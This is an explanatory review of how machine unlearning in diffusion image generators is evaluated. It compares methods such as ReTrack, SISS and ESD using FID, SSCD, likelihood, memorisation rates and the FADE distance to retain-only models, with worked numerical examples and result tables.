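where γ and σ set the strength of the image and the noise. The original model tends to remove the noise and return a. ReTrack trains it to treat x as a noisy version of a retain image b instead, which means predicting the noise as (x − γ·b)/σ. It does this with the ten retain images nearest to a, giving each a weight proportional to

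exp( −‖x − γ·b‖² / (2σ²) )

so that the closest one counts most. Denoising that used to end at the deleted photograph should then end at one of its neighbours. Ordinary training on the retain set continues alongside, to protect the rest of what the model can draw.

### Frequency, likelihood and SSCD

Frequency is the share of generated pictures that show the forgotten image. *ReTrack* measures it for the T-shirts by counting them in 50,000 generated pictures. A simple pixel comparison can distinguish the T-shirts from digits. Even if the count is zero, the true rate could be as high as about 0.006 per cent.

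The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to the exact image. A higher value means the image has become less likely. Unlike frequency, NLL can be measured without waiting for the model to generate the image, because a diffusion model's density can be computed for any image.

Self-Supervised Copy Detection (SSCD) comes from content moderation. In *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022) trained a network to give similar feature vectors to altered copies of one image and dissimilar vectors to different images. The alterations include crops, flips, blur, colour changes, added text and emoji, and composites of two pictures. The SSCD score is the cosine similarity between two such vectors. Pizzi and colleagues count two images as copies only if they come from the same two-dimensional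 source, so two separate photographs of one person are not copies. SSCD therefore suits data unlearning better than CLIP similarity, which depends on what the pictures show.

On Stable Diffusion, *ReTrack* averages the SSCD between the forgotten photograph and 16 images generated from its prompt. On CelebA-HQ and CIFAR-10, which have no prompts, it adds noise to the forgotten photograph for a quarter of the usual steps, has the model remove the noise, and compares the result with the original. At that stage the photograph and the noise are about equally strong. The test therefore gives the model much of the photograph to start from, as image completion does with the visible border. *ReTrack* includes no retain-only model to show how much of the photograph a model could recover without having trained on it.

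### The same FID with and without the photograph

These are *ReTrack*'s averages for the T-shirts and the portraits. "Fine-tuning" means further training on the retain set alone. NegGrad raises the training error on the forget image, while EraseDiff trains the model towards random noise for that image. SISS, the method of Alberti and colleagues, combines fine-tuning with a limited amount of NegGrad.

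| Method | T-shirt frequency ↓ | T-shirt NLL ↑ | T-shirt test: FID ↓ | T-shirt test: IS ↑ | Portrait NLL ↑ | Portrait SSCD ↓ | Portrait test: FID ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.825% | 0.81 | 1.2 | 9.67 | 1.29 | 0.88 | 18.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.360% | 1.14 | 2.2 | 9.52 | 1.28 | 0.89 | 22.2 |
| NegGrad | 0% | 14.84 | 276.7 | 6.60 | 6.93 | 0.14 | 424.6 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0004% | 8.77 | 6.9 | 9.14 | 2.59 | 0.33 | 113.2 |
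| SISS | 0.053% | 4.53 | 3.1 | 9.37 | 1.44 | 0.50 | 22.0 |
| ReTrack | 0% | 8.28 | 2.1 | 9.48 | 1.51 | 0.41 | 21.3 |

On the portraits, fine-tuning and ReTrack have nearly the same FID, but their SSCDs are 0.89 and 0.41, respectively. FID alone therefore doesn't show which model still reproduces the photograph. Forgetting scores alone are just as misleading, since NegGrad has the best scores but ruins the generator. On CIFAR-10, ReTrack lowers SSCD from 0.54 to 0.37, while the Inception Score hardly changes (9.29 before and 9.42 after).

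Alberti and colleagues also trained a retain-only model for the T-shirt test. Its Inception Score was 9.6, the same as the original model's, although the original drew T-shirts and the retain-only model drew none. The T-shirt's NLL was 1.00 in the original model and 6.17 in the retain-only model. SISS raised it to 8.09 and NegGrad to 15.79. Alberti and colleagues count SISS's higher value as an improvement on retraining, but 8.09 is too high if the aim is to behave like a model that never saw the T-shirt.

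The two papers even report opposite effects of fine-tuning on FID for the portraits. Alberti and colleagues found that it improved from 30.3 to 19.6, while *ReTrack* reports that it worsened from 18.0 to 22.2. SSCD stays at about 0.88 in both. *ReTrack* attributes its differences from the earlier results to the number of training steps, but this cannot explain the gap between 30.3 and 18.0, because both scores are for the original model before any unlearning.

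### One copy in a thousand

A calculation in one dimension shows why FID barely responds to a single image. Let the clean pictures have one feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator produces such pictures 999 times in 1,000, and once in 1,000 it produces an exact copy of a training image whose feature value is 20. Its outputs then have

mean = 0.001 × 20 = 0.02

variance = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 20² − 0.02² ≈ 1.399

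so the standard deviation is about 1.183. The Fréchet distance from the clean pictures is

(0.02 − 0)² + (1.183 − 1)² ≈ 0.034

That is about as large as the chance error with samples of 100 numbers. But a service that makes a million pictures a day would publish the private photograph about a thousand times daily.

The example makes FID look more sensitive than it usually would be, because a feature value of 20 is very unusual. Most private photographs look like other photographs. If the copy had a value of 2 instead, the distance would be about 0.000006.

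Small tests can also miss infrequent copying. Alberti and colleagues count unlearning on Stable Diffusion as successful if none of 16 generated pictures is a copy and the average CLIP-IQA is at least 0.35. A generator that copies once in 1,000 pictures would produce no copies among the 16 about 98 per cent of the time. A test would need about 3,000 pictures to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one copy from that generator.

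A generator that only copies can score even better. If it returns training photographs at random, its outputs have the same mean and covariance as the training set, so FID is close to zero. The classifier also receives the same clear, varied pictures, so the Inception Score matches that of the real photographs. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2020) points out that both scores reward slight variations on the training set and miss even blatant copying. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) therefore chose its generators by FID and SSCD together.

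### Memorisation as a score of its own

Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026), in *M3-Score*, propose three separate scores for generated medical scans, using feature vectors from a network trained on such scans:

- Fidelity is a distance between the real and generated sets, computed with Gaussian kernels as in CMMD. Lower is better.
- The memorisation rate is the share of generated scans that lie closer to some real scan than a typical real scan lies to its nearest real neighbour. "Typical" means the median.
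- Coverage is the share of real scans with a generated scan nearby, where "nearby" means no further away than their fifth-nearest real neighbour.

To test the memorisation rate, they replaced a growing share of a diffusion model's brain scans with almost exact copies of real ones. The last row gives the scores of real scans from other patients:

| Set of scans | Memorisation rate | Fidelity distance ↓ | Coverage ↑ |
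|---|---|---|---|
| No copies added | 0.010 | 0.073 | 0.384 |
| 10% copies | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.674 |
| 30% copies | 0.308 | 0.035 | 0.906 |
| 50% copies | 0.506 | 0.017 | 0.982 |
| Other real scans | 0.478 | 0 | 0.970 |

Copying improves both fidelity and coverage, so it would also improve a single score that combined them. The memorisation rate tracks the share of copies almost exactly, so it shows that copying caused the improvement.

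But the last row shows that the ideal rate is about half, not zero. The threshold is a median, so about half of any fresh set of real scans falls below it. A set in which half the scans are copies therefore gets much the same three scores as a perfect generator. Counting the distances that are practically zero would distinguish the two.

The comparison also used only 500 of the 38,781 scans in the diffusion model's training set, so it could not detect copies of the rest. A test of unlearning would have to use the forget set itself as the reference. Even then, one copy in 1,000 outputs would add only 0.001 to the rate.

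### Lower likelihood, same picture

NLL can rise sharply while the generator keeps producing the same content. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the copies vary around 20 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The density at exactly 20 is then about 0.04, which gives an NLL of 3.2. If unlearning moves the copies to 20.05, the density at 20 falls by a factor of e^12.5 and the NLL rises to 15.7, but the generator still produces practically the same picture just as often.

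Real images have far more dimensions, which makes their likelihood even more sensitive. ReTrack raises the average NLL of the portraits from 1.29 to 1.51. If these values are in bits per colour value, the usual unit, the increase over a portrait's 196,608 values is about 43,000 bits. The density at the exact photograph would then have fallen by a factor of about 2^43,000, yet the reconstructions still have an average SSCD of 0.41.

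Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, found a related weakness in the training loss. After a model unlearned a photograph, they searched for slightly altered versions of it that the model could still denoise easily. The easier these were to find, the more likely the photograph was to return when the model later unlearned other images.

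They then deleted 300 portraits one after another and counted a portrait as returned if its SSCD was below 0.7 right after its deletion but at least 0.7 at the end. Their method, LASTING, applies SISS to the most easily denoised neighbour of each portrait instead of the portrait itself. FU, another recent method, unlearns under a limit on the KL divergence.

| Method | SSCD right after deletion | SSCD at the end | Photographs that returned | FID at the end |
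|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISS | 0.29 | 0.42 | 7.9% | 21.8 |
| ReTrack | 0.35 | 0.67 | 49.8% | 28.3 |
| FU | 0.22 | 0.33 | 19.1% | 33.4 |
| LASTING | 0.24 | 0.40 | 3.1% | 23.1 |

FU ends with the lowest average SSCD, but about six times as many photographs return as with LASTING, so the average again hides important failures. The ReTrack figures also show that results from a test immediately after deletion can be badly out of date once the model has handled other requests.

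*Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by recording how each deletion changed the model's predictions and penalising later updates that reverse the change. After 50 deletions, its average SSCD on the portraits is 0.397, against 0.411 for ReTrack. The results vary by about 0.07 between runs, so the difference is weak evidence of an advantage.

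### Copies that SSCD misses

SSCD gives a single score for the whole image. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) finds such scores less reliable when a generator reuses only part of an image, so a private face pasted into a new scene could score low. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) reports that SSCD can miss fine differences in layout and style, and often gives several candidate originals similar scores. *MONET* (2026), which used SSCD to remove duplicates from a large image collection, also shows false matches between pictures built on a common template.

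The SSCD threshold for counting an image as a copy is also a matter of judgement. Kim and colleagues use 0.7, the embryo study uses 0.85, and *BEND* (Leghettas and Püschel, 2026) uses 0.5. An image with an SSCD of 0.6 is therefore a copy under the *BEND* threshold but not under the other two.

Leghettas and Püschel also found a near-copy problem in ReTrack itself. On Stable Diffusion, its weights nearly always fall on a single retain image, because each compressed picture has 16,384 values. If one retain image is further away than another by an average of 0.01 in squared distance per value, the total difference is 164, and with σ = 1 its weight is smaller by a factor of e^82. The image that receives nearly all the weight is often close to the one to be forgotten. Its average SSCD with the forgotten photograph is 0.36, compared with 0.17 for the retain images in general. For 10 of the 48 photographs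 it exceeds 0.5, so ReTrack can teach the model to replace a photograph with something that a copy detector would flag.

The BEND method uses the average of the retain images as its target, and compares mainly coarse structure so that the outputs don't pick up the average's blur. A single BEND model forgets all 48 photographs, with an average SSCD of 0.084 and a CLIP-IQA of 0.81. Three ways of applying ReTrack give SSCDs of 0.094 to 0.120 and CLIP-IQAs of 0.64 to 0.69.

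The advantage in quality is large, but BEND's training procedure selects its settings using SSCD and CLIP-IQA, the same scores used to report its results. An earlier version of the search left out similarity to the retain images. It reached an even lower SSCD (0.063) and a high CLIP-IQA, but its pictures matched their prompts less well. Even the final version lowers the cosine similarity between picture and prompt from 0.287 to 0.246, a loss that CLIP-IQA does not measure.

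### Membership tests

A membership test estimates whether a particular image was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model's loss on it is unusually low. If the test succeeds on the original model but fails after unlearning, that suggests the image has left less of a trace in the model. Unlike SSCD, a membership test does not require the generator to reproduce the image.

The test often fails on the original model. In *UNO* (2025), the best possible loss threshold classified images from diffusion transformers correctly about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure was the same before and after unlearning, so it is almost no help in judging whether unlearning worked.

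*Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that earlier successes depended on unrealistic set-ups. Some models had trained on the same images for far too long. In other studies, the training and comparison images came from different sources, so a test could distinguish them without using the model. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that proof requires knowing how often the test would give a positive result for a model that had not trained on the image, and that nobody can measure this rate without suitable comparison data.

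*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that tests averaged over many images miss leaks about individual ones, and recommends comparing each deleted image's results in the unlearned model with its results in retrained models. This would also catch overshooting, where the loss on a deleted image ends up too high, as it did with NegGrad on the T-shirt. A test that checks only for suspiciously low loss would miss this.

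## Forgetting a painting style, compared with a model that never saw it

*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared unlearned image generators with retain-only models on three painting styles. Every unlearning method tested left the generator further from a retain-only model than it had been before unlearning, even when a classifier detected no trace of the style in its pictures.

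The original model is Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that combines painting styles with everyday objects. The retain-only models were fine-tuned the same way, but without the pictures in the styles of Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh. Four methods then erased one style at a time from the original model: ESD, SalUn, EraseDiff (EDiff) and Scissorhands (SHS). In this experiment, EDiff trains the generator to produce style-neutral pictures when prompted with the style's name. SHS identifies the network connections most sensitive to the forgotten data.

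The comparison is slightly mismatched because each unlearned generator has lost one style, while the retain-only models never saw any of the three. A retain-only model that had trained on Monet might use Monet's style when a user asks for Van Gogh, which these models can't do.

### How FADE compares two generators

Cho and colleagues measure the difference with a score they call FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence). They give both models the same prompt and collect pictures from each. For every picture from the retain-only model, they compute how much more likely that model is to produce it than the unlearned model is. They do the same in reverse for the unlearned model's pictures, and add the two averages:

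FADE = average over retain-only pictures of ln( p_r(x|c) / p_u(x|c) ) + average over unlearned pictures of ln( p_u(x|c) / p_r(x|c) )

Here c is the prompt, x is a picture, and p_r and p_u are the probability densities of x under the retain-only model and the unlearned model. Each average is a KL divergence, so FADE is zero only if the two models produce the same pictures equally often. FADE has no upper limit.

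As an example, suppose a retain-only model responds to requests for Van Gogh with a wavy blue style 90 per cent of the time and a plain picture 10 per cent of the time. Three unlearned models never paint a Van Gogh, but they differ in what they paint instead:

| Unlearned model | Wavy blue style | Plain picture | Unlearn accuracy | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 100% | 0 |
| B | 10% | 90% | 100% | 3.5 |
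| C | 0.1% | 99.9% | 100% | 8.2 |

Unlearn accuracy cannot separate the three, while FADE rises as the plain pictures take over.

The second average is needed because the first can stay low even when the unlearned model produces many bad pictures. Suppose half of its pictures match the retain-only model's and the other half are static. The first average is then only ln 2, about 0.69, because the unlearned model still produces all the right pictures, just half as often. The second average is very large because a retain-only model almost never produces static.

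Computing exact densities for a diffusion model is too expensive, so Cho and colleagues use denoising errors instead. They add known noise ε to a picture and have both networks predict it. A network usually predicts the noise better in pictures that its model is likely to produce. For the first average, the approximation is

ln( p_r / p_u ) ≈ sum over steps t of γ_t · ( ‖ε − N_u‖² − ‖ε − N_r‖² )

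where N_u and N_r are the two networks' predictions. If the squared error at some step is 100 for the unlearned model and 90 for the retain-only model, and the weight γ_t is 0.5, that step adds 5. They use 100 evenly spaced steps. The weights follow from the noise schedule and simplify to

γ_t = β_t / ( 2 · α_t · (1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) )

where β_t is the variance of the noise added at step t, α_t is 1 − β_t, and ᾱ_{t−1} is the product of all the α values up to the step before. The weight is largest when the picture contains very little noise, so errors in fine detail count heavily.

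Retain-only models also differ slightly from each other because training is partly random. Cho and colleagues therefore trained retain-only models with three random seeds and computed FADE between them as a baseline. An unlearned model that reached this baseline would be as close to a retain-only model as another retain-only model is.

### Perfect unlearn accuracy, double the distance

These are the results for Monet and Van Gogh:

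| Model | Monet: unlearn accuracy | Monet: FADE ↓ | Van Gogh: unlearn accuracy | Van Gogh: retain accuracy | Van Gogh: FID ↓ | Van Gogh: FADE ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 84.4 | 0% | 98% | 49.0 | 108.2 |
| Second retain-only model | 100% | 0.27 | 99% | 93% | 49.8 | 1.92 |
| ESD | 100% | 180.9 | 100% | 72% | 67.8 | 209.4 |
| EDiff | 99% | 334.7 | 98% | 66% | 78.9 | 327.8 |
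| SalUn | 74% | 214.6 | 26% | 94% | 59.0 | 216.9 |
| SHS | 77% | 171.6 | 88% | 51% | 102.4 | 149.2 |

On Monet, ESD has perfect unlearn accuracy, but its FADE is more than twice the original model's, and EDiff's is almost four times as high. On Picasso, the original model has a FADE of 86.0, the second retain-only model has 1.03, and the four methods range from 176.3 to 341.5.

The original model and the retain-only model have nearly the same FID (49.0 and 49.8), although only the original was trained on three of the painters. FID is also a poor basis for choosing a method. SalUn has the best FID of the four methods on Van Gogh, but the classifier still recognises Van Gogh's style in 74 per cent of SalUn's pictures.

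The mismatch probably explains the retain-only model's lower retain accuracy. When Van Gogh is the target, Monet and Picasso are among the styles to keep, but this model trained on neither. The benchmark has 50 styles, so missing two of the other 49 would lower the score from 98 to about 94 per cent.

FADE alone would be a poor guide as well. The original model has the lowest FADE of any model except the retain-only one, so choosing by FADE would mean keeping a generator that still paints in Monet's style. SHS ranks first by FADE among the four methods on Monet and Van Gogh, although it does the most damage to other styles. Cho and colleagues note that one can also compute FADE on retain prompts, which should reveal such damage, but their table for image generators covers only the forgotten styles. The results show that none of the four methods comes close to reproducing a retain-only model,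 but not that the original model is the better choice for someone who wants to remove Monet's style.

### A wrong style or no style

The sample pictures help explain the high scores. When a prompt names a style missing from fine-tuning, the retain-only models produce images in a wrong but recognisable style. Requests for Monet give red and blue watercolours, requests for Picasso give dark browns and blues with wavy backgrounds, and requests for Van Gogh give a cooler blue. Each style stays much the same across objects and training seeds.

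ESD and EDiff instead produce pictures with hardly any style, which is what they are trained to do. Their unlearn accuracy is nearly perfect because a plain picture of a dog doesn't count as a Van Gogh. But a model that had never trained on the style would not produce such plain pictures.

The same paper found a similar contrast in language models. When asked about the father of a fictional author, models trained only on the retain data gave plausible professions, such as videographer or dermatologist. A model that had unlearned the author through gradient ascent just repeated the word "narratives".

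A model's unusual behaviour on an erased style can reveal what someone wanted removed, which researchers call the Streisand effect. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) gives this effect as a reason for staying close to a retrained model. An observer could ask a generator for a dog in the style of each painter on a long list. If every name except "Van Gogh" produces some style, the observer can guess that someone erased Van Gogh.

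The discovery does little harm to a famous painter, but it could reveal that a private person's photographs were in the training data and that someone asked for their deletion. Anyone who knows Van Gogh's work can also see that a retain-only model gets his style wrong, but they can't tell whether the style was removed or was never in the data.

Cho and colleagues say an adversary could easily detect the erasure, but they support this with sample pictures and did not test how often an observer would guess correctly. A generator may also produce plain pictures for names it never learned, which would cause false alarms. The argument is convincing for ESD and EDiff in this experiment, where the retain-only models show what an unfamiliar name normally produces.

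### A target value in place of a direction

If the goal is to behave like a retain-only model, the best value of any forget score is the one that a retain-only model gets. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) scores forgetting this way, as the absolute difference in forget-set accuracy between the unlearned model and a retrained model. Zero is best, and forgetting too much counts against a method just as forgetting too little does.

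The target score can be far from the lowest or highest possible score. In the experiments of *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, a model retrained without the forget data still answered 77 to 85 per cent of the forget questions correctly, because it could infer some answers from the retained data. If lower accuracy on these questions is treated as better, a method that reduces it to 40 per cent would rank above the retrained model, even though it has suppressed answers that the retrained model would give.

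In the painting experiment, the target for unlearn accuracy is 99 or 100 per cent, so an upward arrow, meaning higher is better, is nearly right, and the column can't be used to detect excessive forgetting. The CLIP text score, which Cho and colleagues do not report, would probably behave differently. A retain-only model still draws a dog when the prompt asks for a dog in Van Gogh's style, so its score for the whole prompt should be well above that of static.

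An unlearned model can match a retrained model on one score and still differ from it. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* examined 170 unlearned models that had not collapsed. Unlearning brought 132 of them closer to the retrained model's scores on the forget and retain sets, but it made the internal activity of 159 less like the retrained model's. Comparing a score with its target can therefore reveal overshooting, but it can't show that the forgotten data have left no trace.

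The choice of target also affects how we judge methods that push outputs towards noise, such as Li and colleagues'. Noise counts as success in their table, but it is among the worst possible outputs when the target is a model trained only on the retain set.

Cho and colleagues did not test a method of this kind on images, but George and colleagues later used FADE to evaluate TILDE and ten other methods on painting styles. Their results show that FADE can rise sharply when a generator breaks down. Nine of the eleven methods scored between 130 and 400, while Meta-unlearning scored 40,435 and MACE, whose generator had collapsed, scored 67,370.

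Ignoring the style's name is a much milder target than producing static. The method in *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* trains the generator to respond to the erased concept as the original model responds to an empty prompt, so its outputs should be ordinary pictures. An earlier method, SDD, used the empty-prompt response of the model being unlearned as the target, and the model's general quality gradually broke down during training. Using the original model's response is a practical way to avoid this, but it is still the wrong target if a model trained only on the retained data would turn an unfamiliar name into a definite style.

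Many papers still score forgetting by direction, with a higher or lower number counted as better. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), for example, treats a higher share of pictures without the concept as stronger erasure. That is a reasonable way to measure whether the concept appears, but it does not measure whether the generator behaves as if it had never learned the concept.

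### Stable Diffusion had already seen the painters

The retain-only models in this experiment started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had already learned from a huge collection of images that included art. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Opt-In Art* that 32.9 per cent of the images used to train the preceding version, 1.4, contain artwork, which would be more than 191 million images.

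Leaving Van Gogh out of the fine-tuning therefore removes only UnlearnCanvas's version of the style, which looks quite different from the real paintings. The real Van Gogh might even have influenced the blue, wavy pictures that the retain-only models produce. That can't be the whole explanation, because requests for Picasso also produced waves. But the pictures are weak evidence of what a generator would produce if it had never been trained on Van Gogh's work.

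All the retain-only models began with the same weights and differed only in their fine-tuning, so they may resemble one another more than models trained from scratch would, which would also lower the baseline. If two models trained from scratch had a FADE of 50 between them, ESD's 180.9 would still be high, but it would stand out much less than it does against 0.27.

The experiment is still a fair test of removing the fine-tuning data. The original model and the retain-only models have the same history before fine-tuning, and their fine-tuning sets are meant to differ only in the three styles. The results show only the effect of removing that data, which is narrower than the phrase "never saw Van Gogh" suggests.

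To build a generator without art, Ren and colleagues trained one from scratch on about nine million photographs, after filtering out pictures whose captions or content suggested art. After filtering, they still found artwork in 71 of 10,000 images they inspected, down from 315 before. They also replaced the usual CLIP text encoder with one trained only on text, because CLIP may have learned about art from images.

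This generator cannot serve as a retain-only version of Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on 600 million images and uses a different text encoder, so a comparison would mix the effect of removing art with the effects of many other differences. On COCO photographs, the art-free generator has an FID of 23.6, compared with 12.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

A retain-only model might give a painter little protection, because anyone with a few dozen of the painter's works can teach it the style. Ren and colleagues trained a generator on almost no art, then taught it individual artists' styles with a small add-on, using 9 to 50 paintings for each artist. In a user study, 76 per cent of participants preferred its imitations to those that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the artist's name.

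### The cost of a reference model

Ren and colleagues report that training Stable Diffusion 1.4 from scratch took 150,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, while training their art-free generator took 11,432. Even 11,432 hours would be a lot of computing time for each deletion request. *ActErase* (2026) adds that a model retrained on filtered data may still produce the unwanted concept in response to seemingly safe prompts, making another round of filtering and retraining necessary.

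However, a researcher does not need a retain-only model for every request. They can compare unlearning methods on a benchmark where retraining is practical, then use the best one on a larger model. This works only if the methods rank the same way on both, which is uncertain for generators of different sizes and for concepts less clearly defined than UnlearnCanvas's styles. Fine-tuning instead of retraining, as in the painting experiment, takes even less compute but leaves the earlier training in place.

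George and colleagues took this route with TILDE. They fine-tuned a separate retain-only model for each of the three painters, leaving out only that painter's style, which removes the mismatch in the earlier experiment. They still call building a meaningful reference the main practical challenge of using FADE. These are some of their averages:

| Method | Unlearn accuracy for styles ↑ | FADE ↓ |
|---|---|---|
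| TILDE | 88% | 130 |
| UCE | 29% | 138 |
| SHS | 80% | 150 |
| Concept Ablation | 86% | 152 |
| ESD-x | 70% | 200 |
| EDiff | 32% | 287 |

TILDE has the lowest FADE, but UCE's is nearly as low even though the forgotten style remains in most of its pictures. The accuracy column includes cartoon style where the FADE column includes Picasso, but the comparison still suggests that a method can have a low FADE while forgetting very little.

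The table also gives no FADE for the original model or for a second retain-only model. In the earlier experiment, the original model scored between 84 and 108, which is better than TILDE's 130. The values are not strictly comparable, but SHS and ESD scored in broadly similar ranges in both papers, so the original model might have scored better than every method in this table too.

TILDE might not reach zero even if its training worked perfectly, because it takes its target from the original model. Suppose the original model, when asked for a Van Gogh, produces one 99 times in 100 and a plain picture once. Once the Van Goghs are suppressed, nearly all the pictures will be plain. A retain-only model might instead paint most of its pictures in a wrong style, so the two models can produce different results for the same prompt.

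### How far to trust the likelihoods

Because FADE adds up differences over a whole picture, a high value need not mean a visible difference. Stable Diffusion represents a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with 16,384 compressed values. Suppose each value follows an independent bell curve, and unlearning shifts the mean of each by a tenth of a standard deviation. Each value adds 0.1², so FADE is

16,384 × 0.01 ≈ 164

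That is close to ESD's score for Monet, although a tenth of a standard deviation is a small change in any one value. The low baseline shows that retraining with another seed does not cause shifts this large, so unlearning has clearly changed something, but the score does not measure whether a person would notice.

SalUn's results suggest that FADE responds to more than style. The classifier still detects Van Gogh's style in 74 per cent of SalUn's pictures, compared with all of the original model's. If FADE mainly measured how much of the style remained, SalUn should score somewhat better than the original, but its score is twice as high.

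The approximation could be part of the reason. It assumes that denoising error falls short of the true likelihood by a similar amount in both models, and that the models differ little in the last denoising step. Cho and colleagues justify these assumptions by noting that the models share an architecture and most of their training data. This argument is good for two retain-only models but weaker for an unlearned model, whose final training may have optimized for something quite different from accurate denoising.

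Cho and colleagues also take the absolute value of each average before adding them, which can hide errors in the estimates. A true KL divergence can't be negative, but an estimate can be, through sampling error or because the approximation has failed. An estimate of −80 would be a sign of error, but it would add 80 to FADE. Their table gives only the total, so readers would need the two averages separately, with their signs, to check for this.

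These doubts apply more to the size of the scores than to the main finding. Only a very large error could bring 180.9 down to 0.27, and the sample pictures independently show that ESD and EDiff respond to the style's name differently from the retain-only models. The order of methods with similar scores, such as ESD and SHS on Monet, is much less certain.

### When the goal is to block content

Someone who wants a generator to stop producing pornography may not care what a model trained only on the retain set would do. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish removing the influence of training data from suppressing unwanted outputs. A model retrained without the data is free of its influence but may still produce the unwanted outputs.

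CommonCanvas, for example, is a generator trained on openly licensed images. Mickey Mouse appeared in its training data only in things like personal photographs, not in unlicensed copyrighted pictures of the character. CommonCanvas can still draw Mickey Mouse, so an unlearned generator that matched it would probably not satisfy the copyright holder.

One could also leave out the personal photographs, but then it becomes hard to decide what else to exclude. For Spiderman, Bogen and colleagues ask whether the forget set should include people in Halloween costumes. Removing everything related to comic books, spiders, red and blue would be more thorough, but it would also remove much that nobody meant to forget. Each choice gives a different retain-only model and therefore a different target value.

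*How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) uses two targets for image classifiers. For privacy, the model's losses on forgotten examples should resemble its losses on similar examples it never trained on, so that a membership test does no better than chance. For bias removal, the model's error on the forgotten examples should be as high as possible. The upward arrow, which marks higher as better, is therefore right only for bias removal.

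The same division makes sense for generators. *ACE* (2025), which proposes Attentional Concept Erasure, accepts that some damage to related concepts may be tolerable in safety-critical uses if it keeps the target out completely. Erasing "weapon" might make some tools harder to draw. In such uses, a plain picture or even static could be an acceptable answer to a dangerous prompt. The Streisand effect also matters less, because the operator has no reason to hide that the generator blocks weapons.

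But blocking a concept requires more than high unlearn accuracy on ordinary prompts. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) reports that a generator edited with ESD can suppress or produce the same concept depending on the random noise it starts from. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore proposes an upper bound on the probability that the concept returns when someone varies the prompt's internal representation within set limits, and this bound doesn't require a retain-only model.

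An exact bound would require checking every permitted variation and every possible starting noise with a perfect detector, which nobody can do. Sampling gives a weaker guarantee that holds only for prompts and noise drawn the same way, and only if the detector missed nothing.
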